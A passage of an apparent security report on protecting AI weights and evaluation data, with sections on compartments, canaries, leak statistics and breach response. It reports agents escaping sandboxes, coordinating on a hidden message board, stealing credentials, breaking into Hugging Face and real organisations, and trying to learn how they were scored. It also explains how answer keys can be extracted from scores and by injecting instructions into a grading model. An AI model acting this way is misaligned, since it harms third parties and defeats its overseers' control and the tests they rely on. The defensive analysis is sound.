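- Regularly rearranging the weights, without changing what the model does, was meant to stop a thief from fitting together pieces stolen at different times. Brown and colleagues found a way to undo this for a single layer, although recovering a whole model seemed much harder.
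- A hidden watermark recorded when and where a copy was in use. It took a tenth of a second to add to one layer and survived some further training.

They prefer the watermark because it takes few resources and is fairly robust. It can show which copy leaked, which matters a good deal to a provider with copies in several enclaves, but it can't prevent theft. They didn't test it against attempts to remove it, which a capable thief would presumably make.

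### Requirements for SL3 and SL5

To protect its weights from criminals and insiders, a provider can start with RAND's SL3 framework. Its controls address 31 ways of stealing weights that RAND considers highly feasible. The SL5 draft adapts the same NIST catalogue as the SL3 framework, but for a very different purpose.

| | RAND's SL3 framework | SL5 draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2026 | March 2026, as version 0.1 |
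| Attackers | Organised criminals and insiders | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |
| Contents | A set of 262 controls | Only the measures that take years to prepare |
| Timetable | Six to 12 months, in stages | Ready by 2028 or 2029, then in force within six months of a decision |
| Main difficulty | Introducing many controls in a working company | Buildings, chips and staff vetting that may not yet be good enough |

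Thiergart and colleagues leave some of the hardest questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Unlike RAND's own SL5 design, the draft also has to allow for training and research, which need code that can change and much more data.

Most providers should begin with the SL3 controls. A company that expects to train models that could automate AI research should also plan its buildings and discuss chip designs with suppliers now, because it can't add either in six months. Much of the work for SL3, such as finding every copy of the weights, is also necessary for SL5.

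### What providers say they do

Anthropic has published the most specific claims about weights. In May 2025 it introduced protections under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard from its own safety policy. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and a rule that staff computers can run only approved programs. Anthropic also announced "preliminary" egress limits on the places where weights are kept, but outsiders can infer little from that word about how tight the limits were. In the accompanying report, Anthropic admitted that the first version would almost certainly be imperfect.

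Despite the similar name, ASL-3 covered fewer insiders than RAND's SL3. Anthropic's policy at the time listed internal employees among the attackers it should stop, but excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", as quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*. It defined sophisticated insiders as those who had access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access, which made them the people best placed to steal a model.

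The post argues that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, because senior staff at the cloud companies that run its models might be able to take the weights. The disagreement is partly about whether such staff counted as insiders and partly about how well the cloud companies' hardware resists someone with physical access. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy, and by February 2026 it was publishing risk reports under version 3.

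OpenAI said in June 2024 that its research systems restricted outgoing traffic and required more than one person to approve access to weights. The July 2025 *Financial Times* report on the information tents also said that OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline systems and blocked outside connections unless somebody had approved them. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's safety framework recommend stronger security for more capable models and refer to RAND's levels. These recommendations are goals and don't show which controls are already in place.

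Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, among others, for contributing to the SL5 draft. This suggests that the companies take the problem seriously, but it doesn't mean that any of them has built or agreed to build a weight enclave.

Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. For example, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that nobody took weights in an incident it contained within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That may well be true, but Anthropic was reporting on its own systems. The LessWrong post isn't independent verification either, because its argument is based on public documents and general knowledge of data centres.

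An outside auditor could check the inventory for missing copies, measure the egress limit, and try to obtain a key with unapproved software. The methods for these audits are still developing, and the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked creating such methods seventh among their priorities. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security assessments and could benefit from that advice. Until auditors publish results, customers and governments can compare providers' promises but can't tell whose weights are safest.

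## Separating evaluation data from training and from the public

An egress limit does almost nothing to protect a file as small as an answer key, so a provider has to control who can read its evaluation data. These controls have to cover honest employees too, because someone on the training team can ruin a test by mistakenly copying its questions into the training data.

### Two kinds of harm

If a test's answer key leaks, its scores become meaningless. Leaked hazardous material may help someone cause harm, even if no one runs the test again.

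| | Answer key | Hazardous test material |
|---|---|---|
| Who must not see it | Training staff and the model itself | Anyone who doesn't need it, inside or outside the company |
| What to protect most | The answers | The questions, the answers and the model's replies |
| Effect of leaking one question in 200 | Changes the score by half a point at most | May do most of the harm, if it is the worst question |
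| Repair | Write new questions | None |
| When the provider retires the test | It can publish everything | It should destroy the material or keep guarding it |

Training and evaluation data need separate compartments because different people need access to them. Staff who train a model to refuse dangerous biology questions may need hazardous examples, but they mustn't see the ones in the test. Tests also need to be separated from each other. If the provider keeps them all in one compartment, a thief with the password of a contractor who marks arithmetic answers also gets the pathogen test.

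A pathogen evaluation must be kept from training staff and from anyone without a reason to handle dangerous material. The second restriction must also cover records of the model's replies, because a capable model's good answer could be more useful to an attacker than the question.

### Keeping the answers from the model

Each person or system involved in a test can do its job with only part of the data.

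| | Questions | Answers | Model's replies | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question writer | Their own | Their own | No | No |
| Test server | Yes | No | Yes | Total only |
| Grading service | Only if marking requires them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human grader | The ones they mark | The ones they mark | The ones they mark | No |
| Training staff | No | No | No | Total only |

Question writers are often outside experts, and they tend to keep their drafts. A writer who tries out a draft on a public chatbot sends it to an AI company, possibly the one whose model the test will evaluate. It is safer to give writers a text editor inside the compartment, with a model that doesn't store what they type.

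The test server sends questions to the model and collects the replies, so it doesn't need the correct answers. Keeping them elsewhere also protects them from the model, which may look for them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark when they hacked Hugging Face. A provider should treat the model it is testing as a possible intruder and keep the answers on a machine the model can't reach.

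That machine runs the grading service, which receives the replies, compares them with the answers and returns a score. If the service uses another model to mark essays, a reply could contain hidden instructions to reveal the answer key. The service should therefore keep only a number from the marking model's output.

Some tests have no list of answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduces unfamiliar turn-based environments that a model must explore to discover the goal. But a model that could read an environment's program could work out the solution from the code, so the program should run on a separate server that accepts moves and returns only the new position.

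### How scores give away answers

A grading service that returns only scores can still leak the answer key over repeated submissions. Suppose an employee wants the answers to a test of 200 questions with four options each. If the service marks each question right or wrong, the employee can find every answer with three submissions, choosing A for every question in the first, B in the second and C in the third. Any question marked wrong all three times has the answer D.

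If the service returns only the total score, the employee can answer A to every question, then change one answer at a time. If changing question 1 to B raises the total, the correct answer is B. If the total falls, it is A. If the total stays the same, the answer is C or D, and one more submission shows which. Finding all the answers this way takes about 300 submissions on average.

Limiting the number of submissions prevents this. The answer key contains 400 bits of information, two for each question, and a total score between 0 and 200 reveals fewer than eight. Ten submissions therefore reveal less than a fifth of the key. Rounding each score to the nearest five percentage points reduces this to about a ninth of the key. The limit has to apply to the whole team, because otherwise ten colleagues could make ten times as many submissions.

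Repeated submissions can also mislead honest developers. Suppose a team tries 100 versions of a system on a test with 120 puzzles, and each version would solve 20% of such puzzles on average. If the scores vary independently by chance, the highest will be about 29%, and the team may believe it has found an improvement.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, tells companies not to tune their models repeatedly against them. Its 2025 contest attracted 15,154 submissions from 1,455 teams (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The public ranking used one hidden set of puzzles while the contest was open. A second hidden set was used only once, after the contest closed, to decide the prizes (ARC Prize, 2025). A provider can likewise give its developers scores from one set during training and use another only for the finished model.

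### Canaries and checks of the training data

The provider can detect test questions in its training data by putting a canary, a long random string, in every file of the test. The training team's software discards any document that contains the string. Training staff need to know only the string, so they can run this check without seeing any questions. If each copy of the test has a different string, the provider can also identify which copy leaked.

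A canary disappears easily, however. Someone who posts a single question on a forum will probably leave the string out. The provider should therefore look for the questions themselves, which it can do without giving them to the training team:

1. The evaluation team turns every run of ten words in the test into a hash.
2. The training team's software does the same to its own documents and compares the hashes.
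3. The software removes any document that matches and reports only how many it removed.

A list of the matching documents would let the training team find the questions. The check misses translated or reworded questions.

After training, the provider can give the model the first half of the string and check whether it supplies the rest. If it does, the model has almost certainly seen the test data. If it doesn't, the provider has learned very little, because models forget most of what they see only once.

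Wrong answers can also serve as canaries. The provider adds a few questions with a deliberately wrong number in the answer key and leaves them out of the score. A model that gives the same wrong number has probably seen the key. This works best when there are many possible answers. On a four-option question, a model that picks a wrong option at random will choose the planted one a third of the time.

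If an employee checks for leaks of hazardous material by pasting a sentence from, say, a pathogen test into a search engine, the search company receives that sentence. Searching for the random string instead avoids this.

### Public, semi-private and private sets

ARC Prize divides its puzzles according to who can see them.

| Set | Who can see it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research and development |
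| Semi-private | ARC Prize, plus the companies whose models it tests through their APIs | Published scores of leading commercial models |
| Private | A small number of trusted parties | Final scores in the prize contest |

The semi-private set exists because commercial models run on their owners' servers. ARC Prize has to send each puzzle to the company whose model it is testing, so it requires the company to agree to keep none of the data. It acknowledges that some puzzles may leak anyway. ARC Prize's *ARC AGI 2* explains that the private set is for self-contained models, which makes it safer because these models can run without sending the puzzles anywhere.

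ARC Prize also turns off web search during tests, since a model's search queries could put semi-private puzzles on the web. Its donors, which include AI companies, get no special access to the hidden sets. ARC Prize relies on new versions of the test, roughly one a year, to replace puzzles that companies' servers have already received.

ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing models' scores on the public and semi-private sets. If the public puzzles are easier, models should score higher on them, and a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private puzzles have leaked. But the gap also narrows as models approach a perfect score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, eight months after that benchmark came out. At those scores, the comparison cannot detect a leak, and releasing a new version every year may not be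 enough.

A sudden jump in scores is weak evidence of a leak of evaluation data. When Claude Opus 5 raised the record on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% to 30.2% in July 2026, ARC Prize attributed the improvement to better reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

### Testing for a leak

A provider can test for leaks more reliably if it keeps a reserve of unused questions. For example, it could write 400 questions, choose 200 at random for normal use, and lock the others away. Choosing at random makes the two sets about equally difficult.

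Suppose a model later scores 70% on the 200 questions that may have leaked and 60% on the 200 withheld ones. Some of this gap could be luck. The *standard error* measures how large a gap luck typically produces:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 4.7 percentage points

The gap is 10 points, or about 2.1 standard errors. Without a leak, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 2% of the time. With 50 questions in each set, the standard error is 9.5 points, so the same gap is about 1.1 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least this large about 15% of the time.

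A model can produce this gap without memorising many answers. If it memorised a quarter of the exposed answers and got 60% of the rest right, it would score 70% (25% + 0.75 × 60%).

The next table assumes that a leak raises a model's true score from 60% to 70%, and that the provider investigates any gap of more than two standard errors.

| Questions in each set | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Chance of noticing the leak |
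|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.5 points | 1.1 | 17% |
| 200 | 4.7 points | 2.1 | 54% |
| 400 | 3.4 points | 3.0 | 84% |

Smaller compartments therefore expose less in a breach but make leaks harder to detect. If the provider divides 200 questions equally among four compartments, a breach of one exposes only 50 questions, but the provider will probably miss the leak. Writing more questions to withhold doesn't help much, because even with an unlimited number of them, the gap between scores on the 50 exposed questions and the withheld ones would be only about 1.5 standard errors.

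Pairing the questions helps more. The provider writes a variant of each exposed question, with different numbers but the same method, and gives the model both. Suppose the model gets only the original right in 30 of 200 pairs and only the variant right in 10. The gap is still 10 points, but it is now about 3.2 standard errors, because a question that is hard for the model is usually hard in both forms. But variants take experts time to write, and if they turn out slightly harder than the originals, the difference will look like a leak.

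A large gap justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a leak. If a provider tests 20 models that have never seen the questions, it has more than a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm.

ARC Prize makes a similar comparison before it verifies scores that outsiders submit. For ARC-AGI-2, the public and semi-private scores must be within three percentage points of each other, which seems too strict. ARC Prize says the private set has 120 puzzles. If both sets are that size, a system that solves about half the puzzles would miss this range by chance nearly two thirds of the time. ARC Prize has matched the average difficulty of the sets to within one point, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the chance variation. For ARC-AGI-3, the permitted difference is 15 points, so a leak that added ten points to a score could easily go unnoticed.

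### Who could see FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, is unusual because a company that trains models paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. OpenAI owned the problems and could see both the questions and the solutions, except that it would get only the questions for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing.

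Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know any of this. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and didn't get it until after the benchmark was announced in November 2024. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes Epoch AI as saying it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material. A verbal agreement is weak protection for a test whose results can bring a company valuable publicity.

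The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still see the 50 held-out questions. Withholding the solutions prevents only the easiest kind of cheating, because a company with the questions could still pay mathematicians to solve them or train its model on similar problems.

Epoch AI later held back more of Tier 4, the hardest group of problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, by the time GPT-5.4 was released, OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 non-public Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI kept both for the other 20. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 non-public questions and 237 of the solutions.

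These divisions make it possible to run the leak test on real models. The GPT-5.2 figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

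The first row has the same ten-point gap as the invented example, but with only 53 held-out problems, that gap is about 1.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a leak. In Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI called neither of GPT-5.4's gaps statistically significant and said it saw no evidence of over-fitting in GPT-5.2's results.

This is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because the held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier than the other 28. A leak could then have raised the scores on the 28 and still left them below the scores on the held-out problems. A better check would compare OpenAI's models with a rival's that had no access to any of the problems. If the rival's models showed the same gap, difficulty would be the likely explanation. If OpenAI's models did unusually well on the 28 compared with the rival's, that would suggest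 a leak, though with so few problems the difference would have to be large to be convincing.

The arrangement changed again in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a revised benchmark of 338 problems, 12 of them public, and says that OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the rest. The counts for GPT-5.4 predate this revision.

The revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Any wrong solution in the old answer key could now serve as an accidental canary, because a model that had memorised the key would repeat the mistake. This test would be inexpensive to run on the models OpenAI released before June.

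A model can also find answers without a leak. *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that Epoch AI allowed web search in some Tier 4 tests because the problems weren't public and it considered looking up papers legitimate. GPT-5.4 Pro then appeared to solve one problem by using a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about, skipping much of the intended work. Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the test is for. A mathematician would be pleased to find the paper, but the score then measures research skills as well as reasoning. A provider that wants to allow search without exposing the questions can give the model an offline collection of papers.

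### Tests without an answer key

A provider can avoid having answers stolen by using questions that nobody has answered yet. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved mathematics problems, launched in July 2026, in which a program checks each proposed solution. For instance, a program can easily check whether given numbers satisfy an equation, even if nobody knows how to find numbers that do.

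Epoch AI owns this set itself and sells access to the checking programs. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch, though Epoch AI commits in *FrontierMath* to offering everyone access on the same terms. Buyers can submit unlimited attempts, but this matters less than it would for an ordinary test because an answer that passes is normally a real discovery. The main risk is a flaw in the checking program that lets a wrong answer pass.

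Once someone publishes a solution to a benchmark problem, later models may train on it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) proposes a remedy for its public set of 68 problems, all unsolved in August 2026. When Epoch AI compares later models, it can drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends. The models work offline and must write proofs that a computer can check.

Such tests are no use for measuring ordinary ability, because almost every model fails them. In the first official run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. The tests also suit only subjects in which a program can recognise a correct answer. This includes much programming but excludes most questions about whether a biology procedure would work, which are the ones a provider most needs to keep secret.

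### Sharing tests with outside evaluators

An outside evaluator that tests a model through the provider's API has to send its questions to the provider. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's replies for 30 days. ARC Prize refused to run its hidden tests on those terms, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai.

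Anthropic wanted the records to defend against misuse and cyberattacks, but its rule delayed an independent check of the model. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reported that in September Anthropic offered an alternative it said was as private as keeping no data. ARC Prize now lists scores for Fable 5 on its two older tests and for Fable 5.2 on all three.

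Running the model on the evaluator's own computers would protect the questions, but few providers will hand over the weights of their best model. Remote attestation could offer a compromise in which the provider loads the weights, the evaluator loads the questions, and approved software releases only the score. Both sides would depend on that software having no flaws.

Outsiders can't check a provider's score on its own secret tests without some access to the questions, but sharing the questions creates more places to steal them from. If the provider and three evaluators each have an independent 5% chance of having the test stolen in a year, the chance that it is stolen from at least one of them is about 19%.

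Withholding a test also means that fewer people can find its mistakes. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, yet 42% still needed attention. If a provider reports a reassuring score on a test nobody else has seen, that score may be badly wrong even if the provider is honest.

A reasonable compromise is to let the evaluator choose a random sample of questions to inspect. Suppose the provider has 200 questions and 20 of them have wrong answers. An evaluator who inspects 30 has about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 20, and a breach at the evaluator exposes only 15% of the test. The evaluator has to choose the sample because the provider might pick its best questions. Three evaluators with separate samples would see more of the test in total, but a breach at any one of them would still expose only 30 questions.

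For hazardous tests, the evaluator should read the sample in a room at the provider's site and take away only notes. Someone has to check the notes for dangerous details before they leave the site. If that person works for the provider, the evaluator should be able to appeal deletions to someone outside the company who has permission to see the material, because the provider could remove criticism by calling it hazardous.

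## Testing the boundaries and containing a breach

After a provider has put its weights, keys and evaluation data in separate compartments, the best way to find out whether an intruder can get from one to another is to try it.

The provider puts a harmless file containing a random string in each compartment, so that a tester can check the boundaries without touching the weights. It then gives the tester the account of, say, a contractor who marks chemistry answers, and asks them to retrieve the string from the research compartment. If they succeed, the boundary doesn't work, even if the access rules look good.

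A failed attempt to cross a boundary is weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a route across the boundary exists, and a tester finds an existing route half the time. After one failed attempt, the chance that a route exists is still one in three. After three failed attempts by independent testers, it is one in nine.

### Checking what can connect

Network settings can be wrong, so the provider should test the actual connections. A small program in each compartment can try to reach every other compartment and the internet. With ten compartments this takes only 100 attempts, 90 between compartments and ten to the internet, so the provider can repeat the test every day and after every change. Each program should also try one connection that is supposed to work, because a crashed program would otherwise look the same as perfect isolation.

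Two compartments that can't connect directly may still share a service for software packages, backups or logs. A tester can leave a harmless file in that service from one compartment and look for it from the other. This test would have exposed a serious weakness at OpenAI weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The provider can also plant canary credentials, which are passwords or keys that no employee or program has a reason to use. These can raise the alarm while the intruder is still inside, whereas a canary in a test file reveals a leak afterwards. If 10 of 1,000 stored credentials are canaries and an intruder tries 50 at random, there is about a 40% chance of an alert. If just reading a canary triggers the alert, an intruder who copies the whole store will set it off. Backup programs will too, so they need an exemption, which lets anyone who controls the backup program read the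 store without triggering an alert.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an environment that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet and from other agents. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them all use one internal copy of Artifactory, a service that stores packages and fetches new ones from outside.

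*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that Artifactory doesn't keep users' activity separate. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Agents could see which packages others had fetched, and permission to install packages was enough to let them leave messages. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task started a message board this way. By July 13, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

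The board greatly increased each agent's blast radius. When one agent found a password, hundreds of others could use it.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the agents' activity. OpenAI's August technical report dates the first message on an earlier board to May 12. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. An alert the next day led responders to the board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

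The agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed a credential that many agents had shared, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, agents reached the internet again, and they had a new message board that afternoon. OpenAI had repaired particular flaws but kept the shared service. A tester might not have found the unknown flaw that led to the internet, but one with an agent's permissions could easily have found that agents could still leave each other messages, because the board didn't depend on a flaw.

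On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Those credentials let the agents upload datasets, which Hugging Face's servers then opened for processing. Weaknesses in that processing allowed the agents to run their own commands on a production server. The server held credentials for other systems, and in under 13 hours the agents went from one server process to administrator-level access in several *clusters*, groups of servers that Hugging Face manages together.

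| Intended separation | Why it failed | What the agents gained |
|---|---|---|
| One agent from another | All used the same package service | Shared credentials, tools and instructions |
| Sandboxes from the internet | The package service could fetch files from outside | Access to public websites and leaked passwords |
| Hugging Face users' uploads from its production servers | Flaws in the processing of datasets | Control of 41 servers and the credentials on them |
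| One Hugging Face cluster from another | Credentials in one cluster worked in others | Private code, cloud accounts and staff messaging |
| OpenAI's sandboxes from its research infrastructure | A known flaw in the operating system and credentials within reach | 956 of OpenAI's own secrets |

Least privilege worked in one case. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol obtained temporary credentials for a Hugging Face server, but these let it read only information about that server and its workload. The system denied its requests for broader access. Other agents gained more access because they had more powerful credentials.

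The agents downloaded four private code repositories and private data from CyberGym, another set of hacking tests. Hugging Face said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions for ExploitGym or CyberGym (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). They also read operational records of search queries.

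Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked, because the agents had already figured out how ExploitGym generated its answers. Hiding an evaluation's answers does little good if the agent being tested can calculate them.

The last row of the table describes a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. On July 13, agents stole Artifactory's signing key and forged an administrator's token. On July 19, agents running a different model found the key material in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read, and used it to forge another token. That day agents also read the 956 secrets, which included Artifactory's master keys and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

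The evidence for the attack on Hugging Face is strong. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the malicious dataset, the stolen credentials and the movement between clusters before anyone had publicly connected them to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues then examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They had to rely heavily on AI agents they called "often-unreliable", and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. They did not investigate the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account for most of that part.

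### Anthropic's 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. The earliest break-ins happened in April. In the most serious incident, Claude took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

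OpenAI's agents had to find a way out of their test environment, but Claude's was already open to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied it. Claude had been told in its prompt that the environment had no internet access, and neither company knew about the mistake until July.

One attempt to reach an outside website would probably have revealed the problem in April. Reading transcripts is much slower, because only about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including a break-in. Waiting for the victims to complain wouldn't have worked either, because the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed.

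The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner. METR has agreed to investigate, with access to transcripts and Anthropic employees.

Under the stricter rules Anthropic has since set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, hacking tests have no internet access by default, and staff should verify this before every evaluation. The test environment may connect only to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside it. These rules would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents. They are less reliable against agents like OpenAI's, which escaped through a service they had permission to use. The API is also a shared service, so Anthropic should check whether agents can use it to pass messages or reach other systems.

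Anthropic says its tests run on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. That is a sensible boundary, and OpenAI's agents caused more trouble inside OpenAI because its research systems had no boundary as strong. But Anthropic describes no attempt by Claude to reach its internal systems, so the incidents didn't test this boundary.

In both companies' cases, agents left test environments, and neither company reported any theft of model weights. The cases are good evidence that a provider can wrongly believe for months that a boundary exists, and that shared services and stray credentials can connect compartments. They are little help in judging how well a weight enclave or two-person approval would resist a spy who wanted the weights. They also can't show how much compartments reduce losses, because nobody has compared these companies with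 similar ones that had stronger or weaker compartments.

### Vendors, contractors and marked copies

The Hugging Face breach also leaked evaluation data through a vendor. The owners of the private CyberGym files had stored them with Hugging Face and lost control of them when agents broke into the company.

The agents also stored stolen data and tools in someone's outside account on a file-hosting service, using a password that had already leaked online. They took over a CyberGym application that didn't require a login and was hosted by Modal, a cloud company. Modal said its own platform wasn't compromised, so the weak point was the customer's application.

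A provider should therefore include vendors' accounts in its access graph, along with the tests, keys or models that each account can reach. It should also search public websites for its own credentials. The 14 Hugging Face credentials were all in one public dataset, where Hugging Face could have found them before the agents did.

The provider needs to take particular care with contractors who write or mark test questions, because many people may legitimately hold the same material. If one copy leaks, the provider needs to know whose it was. A thief can remove a marker from the file, so the provider can vary the text itself from copy to copy.

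Suppose 20 contractors receive instructions for marking a biology test. The provider finds 12 places where either of two wordings would do, such as "begin" or "start", and gives each contractor a different random combination. If an extract containing six of these places appears online, each innocent contractor's copy has a 1 in 64 chance of matching it, and there is about a 26% chance that at least one of the 19 innocent contractors' copies matches. With ten places in the extract, that chance falls to about 2%.

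Rewording the whole extract with an AI model would remove this evidence. Giving contractors different questions is safer, because a question is usually recognisable after rewording. If 20 contractors each mark a separate set of ten questions from a 200-question test, a leaked question points to one person, and a breach of one account exposes only 5% of the test.

But the provider may want two people to mark each answer, to see whether they agree. It can vary the pairs so that the same two people rarely work together. Each contractor then sees 20 questions. One leaked question narrows the search to two people, and a second leaked question will usually show which of them had both. Even then, the leak may have come from a thief using that contractor's account.

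### The order of response

When a provider finds an intruder in one compartment, it should generally act in this order:

1. **Preserve the logs.** Copy them to storage that the compromised accounts can't reach, and save the contents of affected machines.
2. **Map everything the intruder could reach.** Start from the compromised account on the access graph, then use the logs to see which routes the intruder took.
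3. **Isolate the affected systems.** Disconnect them from the network, but don't switch them off before saving their memory.
4. **Revoke credentials from the control plane downwards.** Secure the login and key-management systems before resetting ordinary accounts.
5. **Replace the exposed encryption keys**, and re-encrypt the files they protect.
6. **Retire the exposed tests**, and bring in replacements.
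7. **Assume that stolen weights will remain usable.**

If data is leaving at that moment, the provider should cut the connection first and do the mapping afterwards.

Preserving evidence helped OpenAI connect the two investigations. On July 20, its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had saved from the agents' outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its breach. If OpenAI had deleted the files, it might have taken longer to discover that its own agents were responsible.

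Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and list the credentials that the intruders had touched. It says this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it ran an open model on its own servers. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company. An AI provider can use its own models, but it should choose one in advance that will do this work, and it shouldn't use a model to investigate itself.

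Revoking ordinary credentials first can waste effort, because an intruder who controls the login system can create a new account as soon as the provider blocks the old one. On July 20 OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created in Artifactory. Anyone with the stolen signing key could still have forged another administrator's token, so removing the accounts wouldn't have been enough by itself.

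OpenAI also had to contain the models that had carried out the attack. By July 23 it had reported that all workloads involving the main model's family were shut down, and it had locked the weights. On July 29 it found another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down. The late discovery is a good reason to finish the inventory of copies before an emergency. OpenAI then moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing their keys.

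OpenAI could find and delete many of the copies of the stolen CyberGym material because its own agents had made them. It should also keep the material out of future training data, since the transcripts may contain answers. A provider doesn't have this control over copies when an outsider steals a test.

An AI provider has few options after an outsider takes its weights. It can look for a watermark if the model turns up, and tell governments and other companies what the model can do. It should also assume that the thief will study the weights for ways to defeat the safeguards on related models.

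The first public account of a breach often contains mistakes. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI revised its account as it learned more, and recommends dated corrections so that readers can see what changed. Dated corrections would also help customers who had acted on the earlier version.

### When a log is missing

A hypothetical breach shows why logs matter. A provider has ten compartments, each with its own test. A thief steals the password of a contractor who marks chemistry answers. The contractor's account can also send jobs to a build service that can read all ten compartments.

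| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The thief steals the password |
| March 11, 9:00 | The thief reads a canary credential and sets off an alert |
| March 11, 9:20 | The provider blocks the account |
| March 11, 10:00 | The access graph shows a route through the build service to all ten compartments |
| March 11, 11:00, with a complete log | Investigators see that the account ran two jobs, both in the chemistry compartment |
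| March 11, 11:00, with a log of the last seven days | Nobody can tell what the account did between March 1 and March 4 |

With the complete log, the provider can establish that the breach was limited to one compartment, so it replaces a few credentials and retires the chemistry test. With the short log, it has to treat the same theft as an organisation-wide breach because it can't rule out access to the other nine compartments.

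Given this uncertainty, the provider should change all its credentials, which is fairly cheap, but it doesn't have to replace everything. Suppose that replacing the other nine tests would cost $1.8 million, and that continuing to use them after a leak would cost $10 million. If there is a 5% chance that the thief copied them, the expected loss from keeping them is $500,000. The provider would do better to keep the tests and check for leaks, unless the chance of theft rose above 18%. If the thief could have reached the weights, the provider can only prepare for the possibility that somebody has them.

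Hugging Face faced a milder version of this problem. On July 16 it was still assessing whether the breach had affected customers' data, and recommended that users replace their access tokens as a precaution. It later narrowed the affected customer content to five datasets.

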